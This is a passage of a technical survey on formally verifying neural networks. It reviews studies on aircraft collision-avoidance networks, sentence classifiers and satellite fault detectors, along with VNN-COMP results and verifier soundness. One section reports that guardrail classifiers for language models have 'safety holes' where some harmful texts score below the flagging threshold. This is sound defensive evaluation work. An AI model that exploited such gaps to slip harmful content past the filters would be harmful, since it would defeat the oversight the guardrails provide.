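In Particle World, the guided shield was on for about 35% of steps on average. When the shield was always on, it replaced only about 8% of actions. So the network's own action was probably acceptable in most of the steps where the unsafe set switched the shield on. Some of these unnecessary activations come from safe points inside mixed boxes and some from the merging, but the published figures don't separate the two.

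Mapless Navigation is a more realistic task, in which a robot steers using seven distance readings from a laser scanner. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou stage to save time, so the regions in which the shield stays off are only probably safe. They point out that even a full proof would not have guaranteed safety, because an obstacle can stand undetected between two laser beams.

### DeepSafe: clusters of training data

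Gopinath and colleagues' tool, DeepSafe, starts from inputs whose correct labels are known. If many inputs with the same label lie close together, the network should give that label to every point among them, so DeepSafe proposes each dense cluster as a *safe* region. For these regions, a sat answer from the verifier refutes the proposal.

DeepSafe uses k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It starts with as many clusters as there are labels and reruns k-means on any cluster that contains several labels, until every cluster has only one. The region around each centre then extends to the average distance from the centre to the cluster's points instead of the largest, because the sparse edge of a cluster may belong to another label.

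For one ACAS Xu network, about 2.66 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one point. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours for each:

- 18 clusters were safe against every wrong advisory.
- 9 were safe against some wrong advisories, and the remaining queries timed out.
- 3 timed out on every query.
- 6 contained a violation.

These add up to 36, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other four. If those four count as unknown, between 18 and 34 of the 40 proposals were correct, a precision of 45% to 85%. This range is a poor estimate of precision for the other clusters, because the 40 proposals were the densest clusters, which were the most likely to be safe.

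The 18 proofs also cover less space than the clusters do. Gopinath and colleagues built the ACAS Xu clusters with Euclidean distance, which Reluplex cannot handle because it involves squares, so their queries used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences on each input. The points within a given Manhattan distance of a centre form a diamond inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius. With five inputs, the diamond fills about 5% of the ball. A violation inside the diamond is also inside the cluster, so the sat answers remain valid, but an unsat answer leaves about 95% of the ball unchecked.

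Dense training data was a fair guide to safe regions for the aircraft network, but the same method failed on a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs. Reluplex found violations in all ten of the densest clusters, and for almost every wrong digit. Gopinath and colleagues confirmed these violations by converting them back into images.

Some violations remained after the stricter queries described earlier. ACAS Xu specialists accepted that these were genuine but regarded them as border cases of little interest.

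### Turning a lookup table into boxes

Irfan, Julian and colleagues used Marabou on a much larger scale in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They worked with a prototype of ACAS sXu, a relative of ACAS Xu for small drones, and trained 50 networks, each with 150 ReLUs, to reproduce a lookup table with 121 million entries. The networks chose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of its states.

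Every entry in the table is a point with a known correct advisory. Irfan and colleagues grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into clusters, then packed each cluster into boxes. For each point, their algorithm stretches an existing box to include it, unless the stretched box would contain a point from outside the cluster. If no existing box works, the algorithm starts a new one. For a typical network, this replaced more than 810,000 points with about 71,000 boxes. As in DeepSafe, the network should be correct everywhere in each box.

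The violation query for a box is sat if some other advisory can score at least as well as the correct one anywhere in the box. In that case, the algorithm cuts the box into four and tests the pieces. It keeps splitting failing pieces until each side is down to 5% of that input's full range, then counts any piece that still fails as entirely wrong. The *robust volume ratio* is the share of the original box on which Marabou has proved the advisory correct. It is a lower bound on the share where the advisory is actually correct, because the advisory may be correct on most of a small failing piece.

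Irfan and colleagues left out five networks that could only ever advise "clear of conflict" and sampled about 1% of the boxes for the other 45, or 36,375 boxes in all. Their account of the running time is unusually complete:

| Boxes | Threads per box | Time allowed or needed |
|---|---|---|
| 36,277 | 4 | finished within 20 minutes, with a median of 3 seconds |
| 95 | 8 | finished within 2 hours |
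| 3 | 96 | finished within 45 minutes |

No box remained unknown. Stopping after the first round would have left only 98 boxes, about 0.3%, unknown, and the precision range from the labelling section would have been very narrow. The paper reports only the volume ratios, not how many boxes contained a violation. The median ratio across the networks was 99.66%. All but four networks were above 95%, and the lowest was 67.03%. Every network had some violations.

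The high ratios apply only inside the boxes. Each box stops at the outermost table points of its cluster, so the space between clusters, where the correct advisory changes, lies outside all of them. A network trained to imitate a table is most likely to go wrong there, which may partly explain why the networks look better by volume than by their 94.4% agreement with the table. The table also describes the intruder's position by distance and angle, while the networks take x and y coordinates, so a box in the table becomes a piece of a ring. Irfan and colleagues replaced the curved edges with straight lines inside the piece, so any violation found is genuine, but thin slivers go unchecked.

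To check whether the violations could cause a collision, they divided the possible encounters into 34.6 million cells and used another verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory that a network could give in each cell. They then used equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this step to get a set of cells that contains every possible encounter. None of these cells was a near collision. When the two aircraft reached the same altitude, the intruder was always at least 1,000 feet away horizontally, twice the required distance.

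All 45 networks give wrong advisories somewhere, but the proof shows that these don't lead to a collision, because the system issues a new advisory every second and can correct itself. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that both aircraft keep constant speeds (186 and 142 feet per second), the intruder never turns, and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. If each turn rate can be off by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation falls to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it falls to 475 feet, less than the 500 feet needed, and the proof fails. This failure may come from the coarseness of the cells, and the original table fails the same test by a wider margin. The analysis also covered only one pair of speeds, while the box queries covered all speeds, so a violation at another speed could still lead to a collision.

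### Slicing curved regions

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) derived regions from the physics of flight rather than from data, as in the studies described so far. They examined VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises pilots to climb, descend, not climb or not descend. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs each.

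An advisory is *safeable* if following it for one second still leaves time for a stronger or opposite advisory to prevent a collision. If a system always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable position never collides with the aircraft. A violation is therefore an input where the network gives an advisory that is not safeable even though a safeable one exists.

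These regions are not boxes. An aircraft that accelerates at a constant rate follows a parabola, so the edge of a region is curved, and it shifts with the aircraft's initial climb rate. Julian and colleagues converted the regions in three steps:

1. They divided the climb rates into 100 ranges, each 2 feet per second wide, and used the worst case in each range.
2. They replaced the curved edges with straight segments that enclose the whole unsafe region.
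3. They cut the result into thin slices of time, each with one sloping line as its lower limit on altitude and another as its upper limit.

A slice is a trapezium rather than a rectangle, but Reluplex accepts it because its edges are linear. Marabou also accepts linear constraints, so if a box with separate bounds on each input is too crude, a user can add constraints that combine inputs.

Reluplex ran 42,032 queries in 11 hours on nine threads, averaging about 8.5 seconds of thread time per query. It returned sat, indicating a violation, for 3,957 queries, or 9.41% (the paper prints 9.14%). In about two-thirds of the violations, the network advised "clear of conflict" when it should have given a warning. In one example, it gave this advice when the intruder was close in both altitude and time, which is plainly dangerous.

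The straight edges enclose more than the true unsafe region, so some of the witnesses might have been false alarms from the extra space. Julian and colleagues tested this with another 143,048 queries, using segments of five different lengths, placed first outside the curves and then inside. Each version produced exactly 1,476 violations, so the straight edges did not cause them. They didn't run a similar test for the worst-case climb rates, which also enlarge the regions.

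A harder problem is that many violations occur where two unsafe regions touch. Only "climb" is acceptable on one side of the meeting point, and only "descend" on the other. To avoid every violation, the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no trained network can be expected to do. Julian and colleagues consider this requirement too strict and suggest excluding places where only one advisory is safeable. They don't say how many of the 3,957 violations this would remove, so 3,957 is an upper limit on the number of serious faults these queries found.

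They also plotted the witnesses on a map to see where the networks fail. The map shows vertical stripes because Reluplex tends to return points on the edge of a region instead of in the middle. Each witness proves that its slice contains a violation, but the witnesses together give a distorted picture of where violations are common. Sampling inside the sat slices would give a more representative picture.

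### Boxes that contain impossible inputs

A verifier treats every point in a box as a possible input. In Particle World, the queries let the agent's position and its distances to the obstacles vary independently, although in a given arena the position determines the distances. Some violating points may therefore be inputs that cannot occur.

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty with a fault detector for satellites in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*. The detector measures friction in a reaction wheel, a spinning disc that turns the satellite, and condenses the measurements into histograms. Two networks with ten ReLUs each then classify the histograms by type and urgency of fault. The researchers wanted to know whether noise in the measurements could change the classification, but the program that computes the histograms was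 too complex for formal analysis.

The researchers added random noise to a series of measurements ten times, computed a histogram from each noisy copy, and took the smallest box containing all ten histograms. Marabou checked each box with three queries, one for each wrong class. The networks were tiny, and every query finished. In one case, with noise at 0.5% of the signal, Marabou found a histogram in the box for which the network classified a fault of the lowest urgency as one of the next level.

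Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the box is not guaranteed to contain the true set of noisy histograms or to lie within it. An eleventh noisy copy might produce a histogram outside the box, so an unsat answer doesn't guarantee robustness to the noise. The box may also contain histograms that no noise could produce, so a sat answer doesn't prove a real failure. Increasing the number of noisy copies from 10 to 100 made the boxes about 2% wider and took roughly nine times as long. This suggests that the first problem is small, but adding copies doesn't fix the second. Confirming that a sat answer is a real failure would require finding noisy measurements that produce the witness.

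Adding linear constraints can remove some impossible or irrelevant points from a region. Longuet and colleagues used such constraints to look for larger regions in which the classification is certain. The box around all histograms of one fault class overlapped with the boxes of other classes, so they added limits on a weighted sum of the histogram's bars. Marabou then proved that the network correctly classifies every histogram within both the box and the limits. The limits excluded 11% of the known histograms of the lowest urgency level and none of the highest. For the middle level, they found no suitable set of constraints.

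### Boxes around sentences

The gap is widest for text. A text classifier receives each sentence as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another network computes from the sentence. Sentences with similar meanings should have nearby embeddings, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two classifiers. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully, and the other recognises medical questions. Each network takes an embedding of 30 numbers. The researchers built two kinds of box. One was a cube around a known sentence's embedding, within which each number can change by up to a fixed amount. The other was the smallest box containing the embeddings of a sentence and several rewordings of it, made by adding typing errors, changing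 words or asking a language model to rephrase it. They rotated the axes first to make the boxes fit more tightly.

They ran Marabou and ERAN (used as an incomplete verifier) and measured the share of boxes on which each proved that the label never changes. They also generated new variations of the sentences and counted how many fell inside the boxes.

| Classifier | Boxes | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New sentences inside the boxes |
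|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67% | not given | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | cubes, ±0.05 | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | cubes, ±0.005 | 97.86% | not given | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | cubes, ±0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions | rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

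The smallest cubes have the best proof rates, but they contain hardly any sentences besides the ones at their centres. Nearly 98% of the small medical cubes are provably safe, but all of them together contain only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Judged by proof rate alone, this would look like the best result in the table.

Boxes built from rewordings do better on both measures than cubes of similar size, which supports shaping regions around realistic inputs. However, the last column counts sentences in all the boxes of a set, including the 88% of word-change boxes that Marabou did not prove, so the share of new sentences that fall in a proved box could be much lower than 47.67%. The new sentences also came from the same kinds of rewording as the boxes, which may exaggerate the advantage.

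On the larger medical cubes, Marabou proved 38% of the boxes safe and ERAN proved 5%. Counting ERAN's unknown answers as violations would therefore have mislabeled about a third of all these boxes. Marabou's failures are harder to interpret because the proof rate doesn't separate violations from timeouts. When the proof rate is 11.69%, the other 88.31% of boxes may include timeouts as well as violations.

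The word-change boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ per cent of the box that encloses all the training sentences, yet they contain almost half of the new sentences. Uniform sampling, which ε-ProVe relies on, would almost never draw a point near a real sentence. A violation rate measured by volume would therefore be based almost entirely on meaningless points.

An unsat answer means that the label stays the same across a region, but some sentences in that region may need a different label. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrased sentence no longer asks whether the other party is a robot. If its embedding lies in a box where Marabou has proved that the label never changes, the proof implies that the network labels it wrongly.

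### Guardrail classifiers for language models

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's prompts and replies for harmful content. They trained three, based on the older models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These models are far too large for Marabou, so the researchers analysed only the last step, after the model has turned the text into a single list of numbers x. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers, converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and flags the text as harmful if the score exceeds a threshold.

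They drew boxes around the lists of numbers for 10,000 texts known to be harmful. The classifier should flag every point in such a box, so a violation is a point with a score at or below the threshold. No search is necessary to find one. Because the sigmoid always rises, the lowest score occurs where the weighted sum is lowest, and that value is

z_min = Σ min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i) + b

where w_i are the weights, l_i and u_i the bounds of the box, and b the bias. This is the interval calculation used on box C of the toy network. It was loose there because two hidden nodes depended on the same inputs, but it is exact for a single weighted sum. The method therefore gives a definite sat or unsat answer almost instantly, without an SMT solver and without timeouts.

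The verifier returned sat for all three classifiers at both tested thresholds, whether the region was one large box or several smaller ones. Kezins and colleagues take this as mathematical proof of "safety holes". However, a sat point in this space is only a list of numbers. There is no way to turn it back into text, and it may not correspond to any text.

To show that the holes were real, the study ran the classifiers on the 10,000 harmful texts. Some scored far below the thresholds. The lowest score was 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.13), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.15) and 0.003 for Llama (threshold 0.80), where each threshold is the lower of the two used for that model. These failures are real, but they weaken the case for using boxes. The single large box contains all 10,000 texts by construction, so if any text scores below the threshold, the verifier must return sat. Running the classifier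 on the texts finds the same failure and gives a readable example. The smaller boxes might have added information, because a cluster can leave out the lowest-scoring texts, but the study reports one answer for each set of boxes and doesn't say how many boxes in the set failed.

The boxes also fit the harmful texts poorly. In a test with new texts, the large box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the harmful ones, but only 56% of the texts in it were harmful, so a low score in that box may be correct. The box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful texts, so even an unsat answer would not have covered the other 77%.

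As an alternative, Kezins and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful texts and calculated that 90% of the probability lies above the main threshold for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Unlike a box, a Gaussian gives more weight to the places where texts are common. But on 100 real harmful texts at the same thresholds, the classifiers caught 85%, 100% and 86% respectively. BERT's two figures differ by 31 percentage points, so the Gaussian estimates depend heavily on how well a Gaussian describes the data.

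### Comparing the counts

| Study | Regions checked | Sat | Unsat | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | boxes labelled safe, five policies | not given | not given | not given |
| Gopinath and colleagues, ACAS Xu | 40 clusters | 6 | 18 | 12, with 4 more unexplained |
| Gopinath and colleagues, digits | 10 clusters | 10 | 0 | none that affect the labels |
| Irfan and colleagues | 36,375 boxes | given by volume only | given by volume only | 0 after longer limits |
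| Julian and colleagues | 42,032 slices | 3,957 | at most 38,075 | not mentioned |
| Longuet and colleagues | boxes around noisy histograms | given as rates | given as rates | 0 |
| Casadio and colleagues, word changes | 3,400 boxes | not separated | 11.69% | not separated |
| Kezins and colleagues | two sets of boxes for each of three classifiers | all | none | cannot occur |

Only Irfan and colleagues show how the number of undecided regions fell as they allowed more time. The VerticalCAS study doesn't report how many slices timed out. Any that did are counted among the slices without a known violation, so the true share of slices with a violation could be higher than 9.41%. The shielding study doesn't report timeouts either, and there a timeout could leave a robot unprotected.

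Network size explains much, but not all, of the difference in running time. Marabou took a median of three seconds on networks with 150 ReLUs, whereas Reluplex failed to finish 12 of 40 ACAS Xu clusters within 12 hours each on a network with 300. Yet the same program averaged under nine seconds on the 270 ReLUs of VerticalCAS, where the slices were thin. More ReLUs stay in one phase when the region is smaller, so splitting a region may help more than raising the time limit.

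None of these studies took a list of regions proposed as unsafe and measured how many were true positives. In nearly every case, the verifier checked regions where the network was supposed to behave well. The VerticalCAS slices mark places where a particular advisory would be dangerous, but nobody had predicted that the networks would give it there.

The 60,000 unsafe boxes from Particle World would be a good place to start testing the strong reading, that every point in a box is unsafe. Sampling or Marabou has already found a violation in each original box, which settles the weak reading. To test the strong one, Marabou would need at most four safe-point queries per box, one for each safe direction of movement, on networks with only 32 ReLUs. The results would show how much of the unsafe set is unsafe throughout, before any merging adds to it.

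## What the verification competitions show about reach and reliability

Each of the studies above ran one or two verifiers on its own networks, under its own time limits. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, runs many verifiers on the same queries. Its published results are therefore a better guide to which queries current tools can finish and how often their answers are wrong.

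### Rules and scoring

A competing verifier receives a network in the ONNX format, a specification in VNN-LIB and a time limit. Related queries form a *benchmark*, whose time limits normally total at most six hours. Each team picks one of several Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, some with many processor cores and some with a GPU. Teams also choose their tools' settings, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that they had to do so before the organisers published the final test queries.

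A tool gets 10 points for a correct sat or unsat answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". The organisers then express each tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, counting a negative total as zero, and add up its percentages across benchmarks. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 93.75% likely to be right, which is a much lower standard than proof. SobolBox, which infers unsat from samples, earned points for 204 unsat answers in 2026 and received only two penalties.

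### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The main ("regular") track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Score | Correct sat | Correct unsat | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
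| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| Act | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 queries (94%) and Vibecheck 3,108 (92%). Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines known techniques, such as bound propagation and linear programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. It beat verifiers that research groups had developed for years, and it received no penalties.

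SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but gave only 27% as many correct unsat answers. A simple search will therefore confirm most of the proposed unsafe regions that any tool can confirm. Stronger verifiers are needed mainly to rule out false positives.

### Routine queries and hard ones

The next table compares the winner with PyRAT, which came third, on ten of the benchmarks.

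| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP (sentence boxes) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 96.9% |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 97.3% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor stability) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 100% | 10.0% |
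| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 55.0% |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80.0% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 35.0% |

Checking boxes on small ReLU networks with few inputs is now mostly routine. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries in the ACAS Xu benchmark within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including the four φ1 queries on which Reluplex timed out. Nine of the 13 tools solved at least 95% of the queries.

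Like the boxes of Casadio and colleagues, the SafeNLP boxes surround sentences and their rewordings. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 boxes with only 20 seconds for each, finding that 418 were safe and 662 contained a violation.

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its queries, some of which change only one pixel. Transformers contain several kinds of curved function that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The LSNC-ReLU network is tiny, but its queries concern stability across ring-shaped sets of states, and no tool outside the top two solved more than 11% of them.

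None of the benchmarks that the organisers describe covers a whole language model, and SafeNLP checks only a small classifier of sentence embeddings.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured how often α,β-CROWN still times out on image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. He ran it on six classifiers, using 10,000 test images for each and allowing 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out, with rates ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

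Even a few per cent of timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Two of these networks classify small photographs whose pixels may each change by up to 2/255 of their range. α,β-CROWN certified the standard network on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%, so the network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of them. For a wider version, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network looks less robust if timeouts count as failures, but it could be the more robust of the two.

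Kaulen then chose 60 of the queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, or 63%, with an average time limit of six minutes. The rate was low because Kaulen deliberately chose hard queries; the same tool had finished 95% of the full set.

Other benchmarks are selective too. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic bounding method could already certify. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Many teams also tailor their methods to individual benchmarks, most of which have been public for years. Success rates on a new network with default settings will probably differ. They may be lower on unusual architectures and higher on easy regions that a benchmark designer would have excluded.

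### Marabou's record

Marabou came second overall in 2023 and scored highest among the tools that ran without a GPU, according to Wu and colleagues' description of Marabou 2.0. In 2024 it came third of eight (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), but dropped to fourth when the organisers corrected for formatting errors in other tools' output.

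Its 2024 results varied greatly with the type of network. It solved 179 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries and every query on two other benchmarks, one about aircraft maintenance and one about an aircraft taxiing controller. On the large image networks it could find violations but not prove their absence:

| 2024 benchmark | Marabou, sat | α,β-CROWN, sat | Marabou, unsat | α,β-CROWN, unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
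| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 32 | 0 | 117 |
| TinyImageNet | 43 | 43 | 0 | 131 |

On networks like these, Marabou could confirm nearly as many unsafe regions as the winner, but every false positive would have stayed unknown.

Marabou also received 403 penalties in 2024, 402 of them on SafeNLP. Brix and colleagues do not explain the cause, but at least 118 of the SafeNLP penalties were apparently for reporting violations that do not exist. α,β-CROWN found violations in 659 of that year's SafeNLP boxes and proved the other 421 safe. Marabou earned points for 375 sat answers, so at most 284 of its penalties can concern boxes with violations. The remaining penalties, at least 118, must concern boxes that α,β-CROWN proved safe, where only a sat answer can be wrong. The fault may lie in the solver, in the script that ran it or in the way it wrote out witnesses. A user who accepted those sat answers without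 running the witnesses through the network would have labelled at least 118 safe boxes as true positives.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and Marabou is not among them. The paper mentions that an eighth team withdrew but does not name it. Marabou did not enter in 2026. Its absence is no evidence that its answers have become less reliable, and research on it has continued, including the work on learned conflicts and lookahead lemmas described above. But the competition has not tested any version newer than the one from 2024, so nobody knows where the current version would rank. The field has also moved to GPUs. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 chose a GPU machine, and the other three finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

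The ACAS Xu queries and time limit have stayed the same, so results from different years can be roughly compared. Marabou solved 179 queries in 2024, the same number that Bright solved in 2026. Marabou remains a reasonable choice for small controllers like these, but based on the 2024 results, a GPU-based tool is a better choice for large image networks.

### What the penalties mix together

The competition's table of errors has the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. It combines failures that would have very different consequences for a candidate region:

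- an unsat answer for a box that contains a violation, which hides a real danger
- a sat answer for a safe box, which raises a false alarm
- a correct sat answer with a missing or invalid witness, which someone could repair by searching again

Agate's 955 penalties are an extreme example. Its developer says a last-minute bug in the code that writes out witnesses made them invalid. On SafeNLP it received 661 penalties, almost exactly the number of boxes with a violation, so it had probably recognised nearly all of those boxes. But the bug may not explain all the penalties, because Agate received 15 on a power-grid benchmark where α,β-CROWN had proved all but seven of the 69 queries unsat.

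Formatting alone can also produce large error counts. In 2024 NeuralSAT received 281 penalties and finished last with a score of zero because its sat answers, though correct, did not follow the expected format. With the format corrected, it came second.

In 2026, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58 came from SafeNLP. The published totals don't show how many were for wrong unsat answers and how many were for bad witnesses. NeuralSAT's other eight penalties came from a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations, as did α,β-CROWN's only penalty. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" on all 94 of those queries, it would have scored about 1,866 and taken third place from PyRAT.

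The 12 tools other than Agate gave 24,126 correct answers and received 180 penalties, a rate of 0.7%. This is an upper limit on the rate of logical errors the organisers detected, but the actual error rate could be higher because the organisers rarely know the true answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the sat answer if its witness is valid and the unsat answer if it is not.

### When a witness is only just a violation

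Since a witness can overturn another tool's proof, the competition needs an exact test for witnesses. Suppose the query on box C of the toy network is whether any input gives y ≥ 0.20005. The largest output on the box is 0.2, so the correct answer is unsat. One tool proves this, and another returns sat with the witness (0.65, 0.6), where y = 0.2.

If the organisers accept outputs that miss the threshold by up to 0.0001, this witness counts as valid and the correct proof counts as an error. The tolerance in effect lowers the threshold to 0.19995, which changes the query and its answer. A tolerance on the inputs causes a similar problem. At (0.65, 0.6001) the output is 0.2002, which exceeds the threshold, but the point lies just outside the box.

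In 2025 the organisers discovered that, because computers round, the same witness could violate a property on one machine and not on another. They therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted witnesses whose outputs came within 0.000001 of a violation. The tolerance raised SobolBox's penalties from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NNV's from none to 19. Each tool's number of correct unsat answers fell by as much as its penalties rose, so every new penalty was for an unsat answer that had counted as correct without the tolerance.

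The 2026 rule treats inputs and outputs differently. The input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports and recompute it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. Then there are three possible outcomes:

1. If the recomputed output also meets the specification exactly, the witness is correct. It earns 10 points, and any tool that returned unsat receives a penalty.
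2. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the witness still earns 10 points, but it cannot be used against an unsat answer.
3. If the output misses by more than that, the tool that returned sat receives a penalty.

In the example, the witness (0.65, 0.6) and the proof of unsat would both earn full points, while (0.65, 0.6001) would be rejected. A competition can fairly award points to two contradictory answers, but a candidate region needs one label. If a witness passes only because of the tolerance, the region should be marked as borderline until a more precise calculation settles whether it is unsafe.

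Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its verdict on a very close case is reproducible but not necessarily true.

### Unsat answers that nobody can refute

The vision-transformer benchmark shows a larger gap in the scoring. The benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation, as well as images that a basic bounding method could certify. Act returned unsat on all 200 remaining queries, α,β-CROWN on 123 and Vibecheck on 111. No tool found a violation, so all these answers counted as correct and Act took first place on the benchmark.

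Act may have a much better method for transformers, or some of its answers may be wrong. It was penalized on two other benchmarks, but that doesn't show whether its answers on this one are wrong. The benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they filtered out the queries with known violations.

In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's competition version could return a wrong unsat on transformers of this kind. Marabou passed the query to Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no solution existed even though a counterexample was expected. On a benchmark without known violations, each such answer would have earned 10 points.

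## Wrong answers: tests with known results and floating-point arithmetic

The soundness argument for Marabou's search applies to a procedure that uses exact arithmetic, but the actual program may contain bugs, and it rounds its calculations. An upper bound that should be 0.2100001 may therefore come out as 0.2099999, which would wrongly rule out a violation at 0.21. Even a perfect verifier analyses an idealised network, whereas the deployed network rounds after almost every operation and so computes a slightly different function.

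How such an error affects a candidate region depends on the query:

| Wrong answer | On the violation query | On the safe-point query |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | an unsafe region is discarded as a false positive | a mixed box passes as wholly unsafe |
| sat | a safe region is kept as a true positive | a wholly unsafe box passes as mixed |

A wrong unsat on the violation query does the most harm, because the user drops a dangerous region and has no reason to look at it again. A wrong sat is easier to catch, since running the network on the witness usually exposes it.

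### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Testing a verifier for false proofs is difficult because nobody knows the right answers to hard queries. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain violations at points chosen in advance.

Zhou and colleagues generated random inputs, gave each one of two labels at random, and drew a box around each by letting every coordinate change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. In half of the boxes they picked a second point, close to a corner, where the network was supposed to give the wrong label. The training objective had two conflicting parts. One pushed the network towards the wrong label at the chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a large one made the point easy to find. The other trained the network to remove any violations that an attack found in the boxes. Training only on the newest attack points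 tended to undo earlier progress, so they kept the points from the last 300 rounds. In a test on four of the settings, no hidden violation survived when they trained without these stored points.

The benchmark was built by planting 260 violations in 26 small networks, then attacking each box again from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. It keeps the 206 violations that these attacks did not find. A verifier's own quick search will rarely find them either, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof of safety it reports for these boxes is false.

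Converting the published percentages into counts gives these results, with a limit of 100 seconds per query:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
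| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | none |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | vision transformers (19), tanh (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | none |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the transformers, which account for the other 20 violations.

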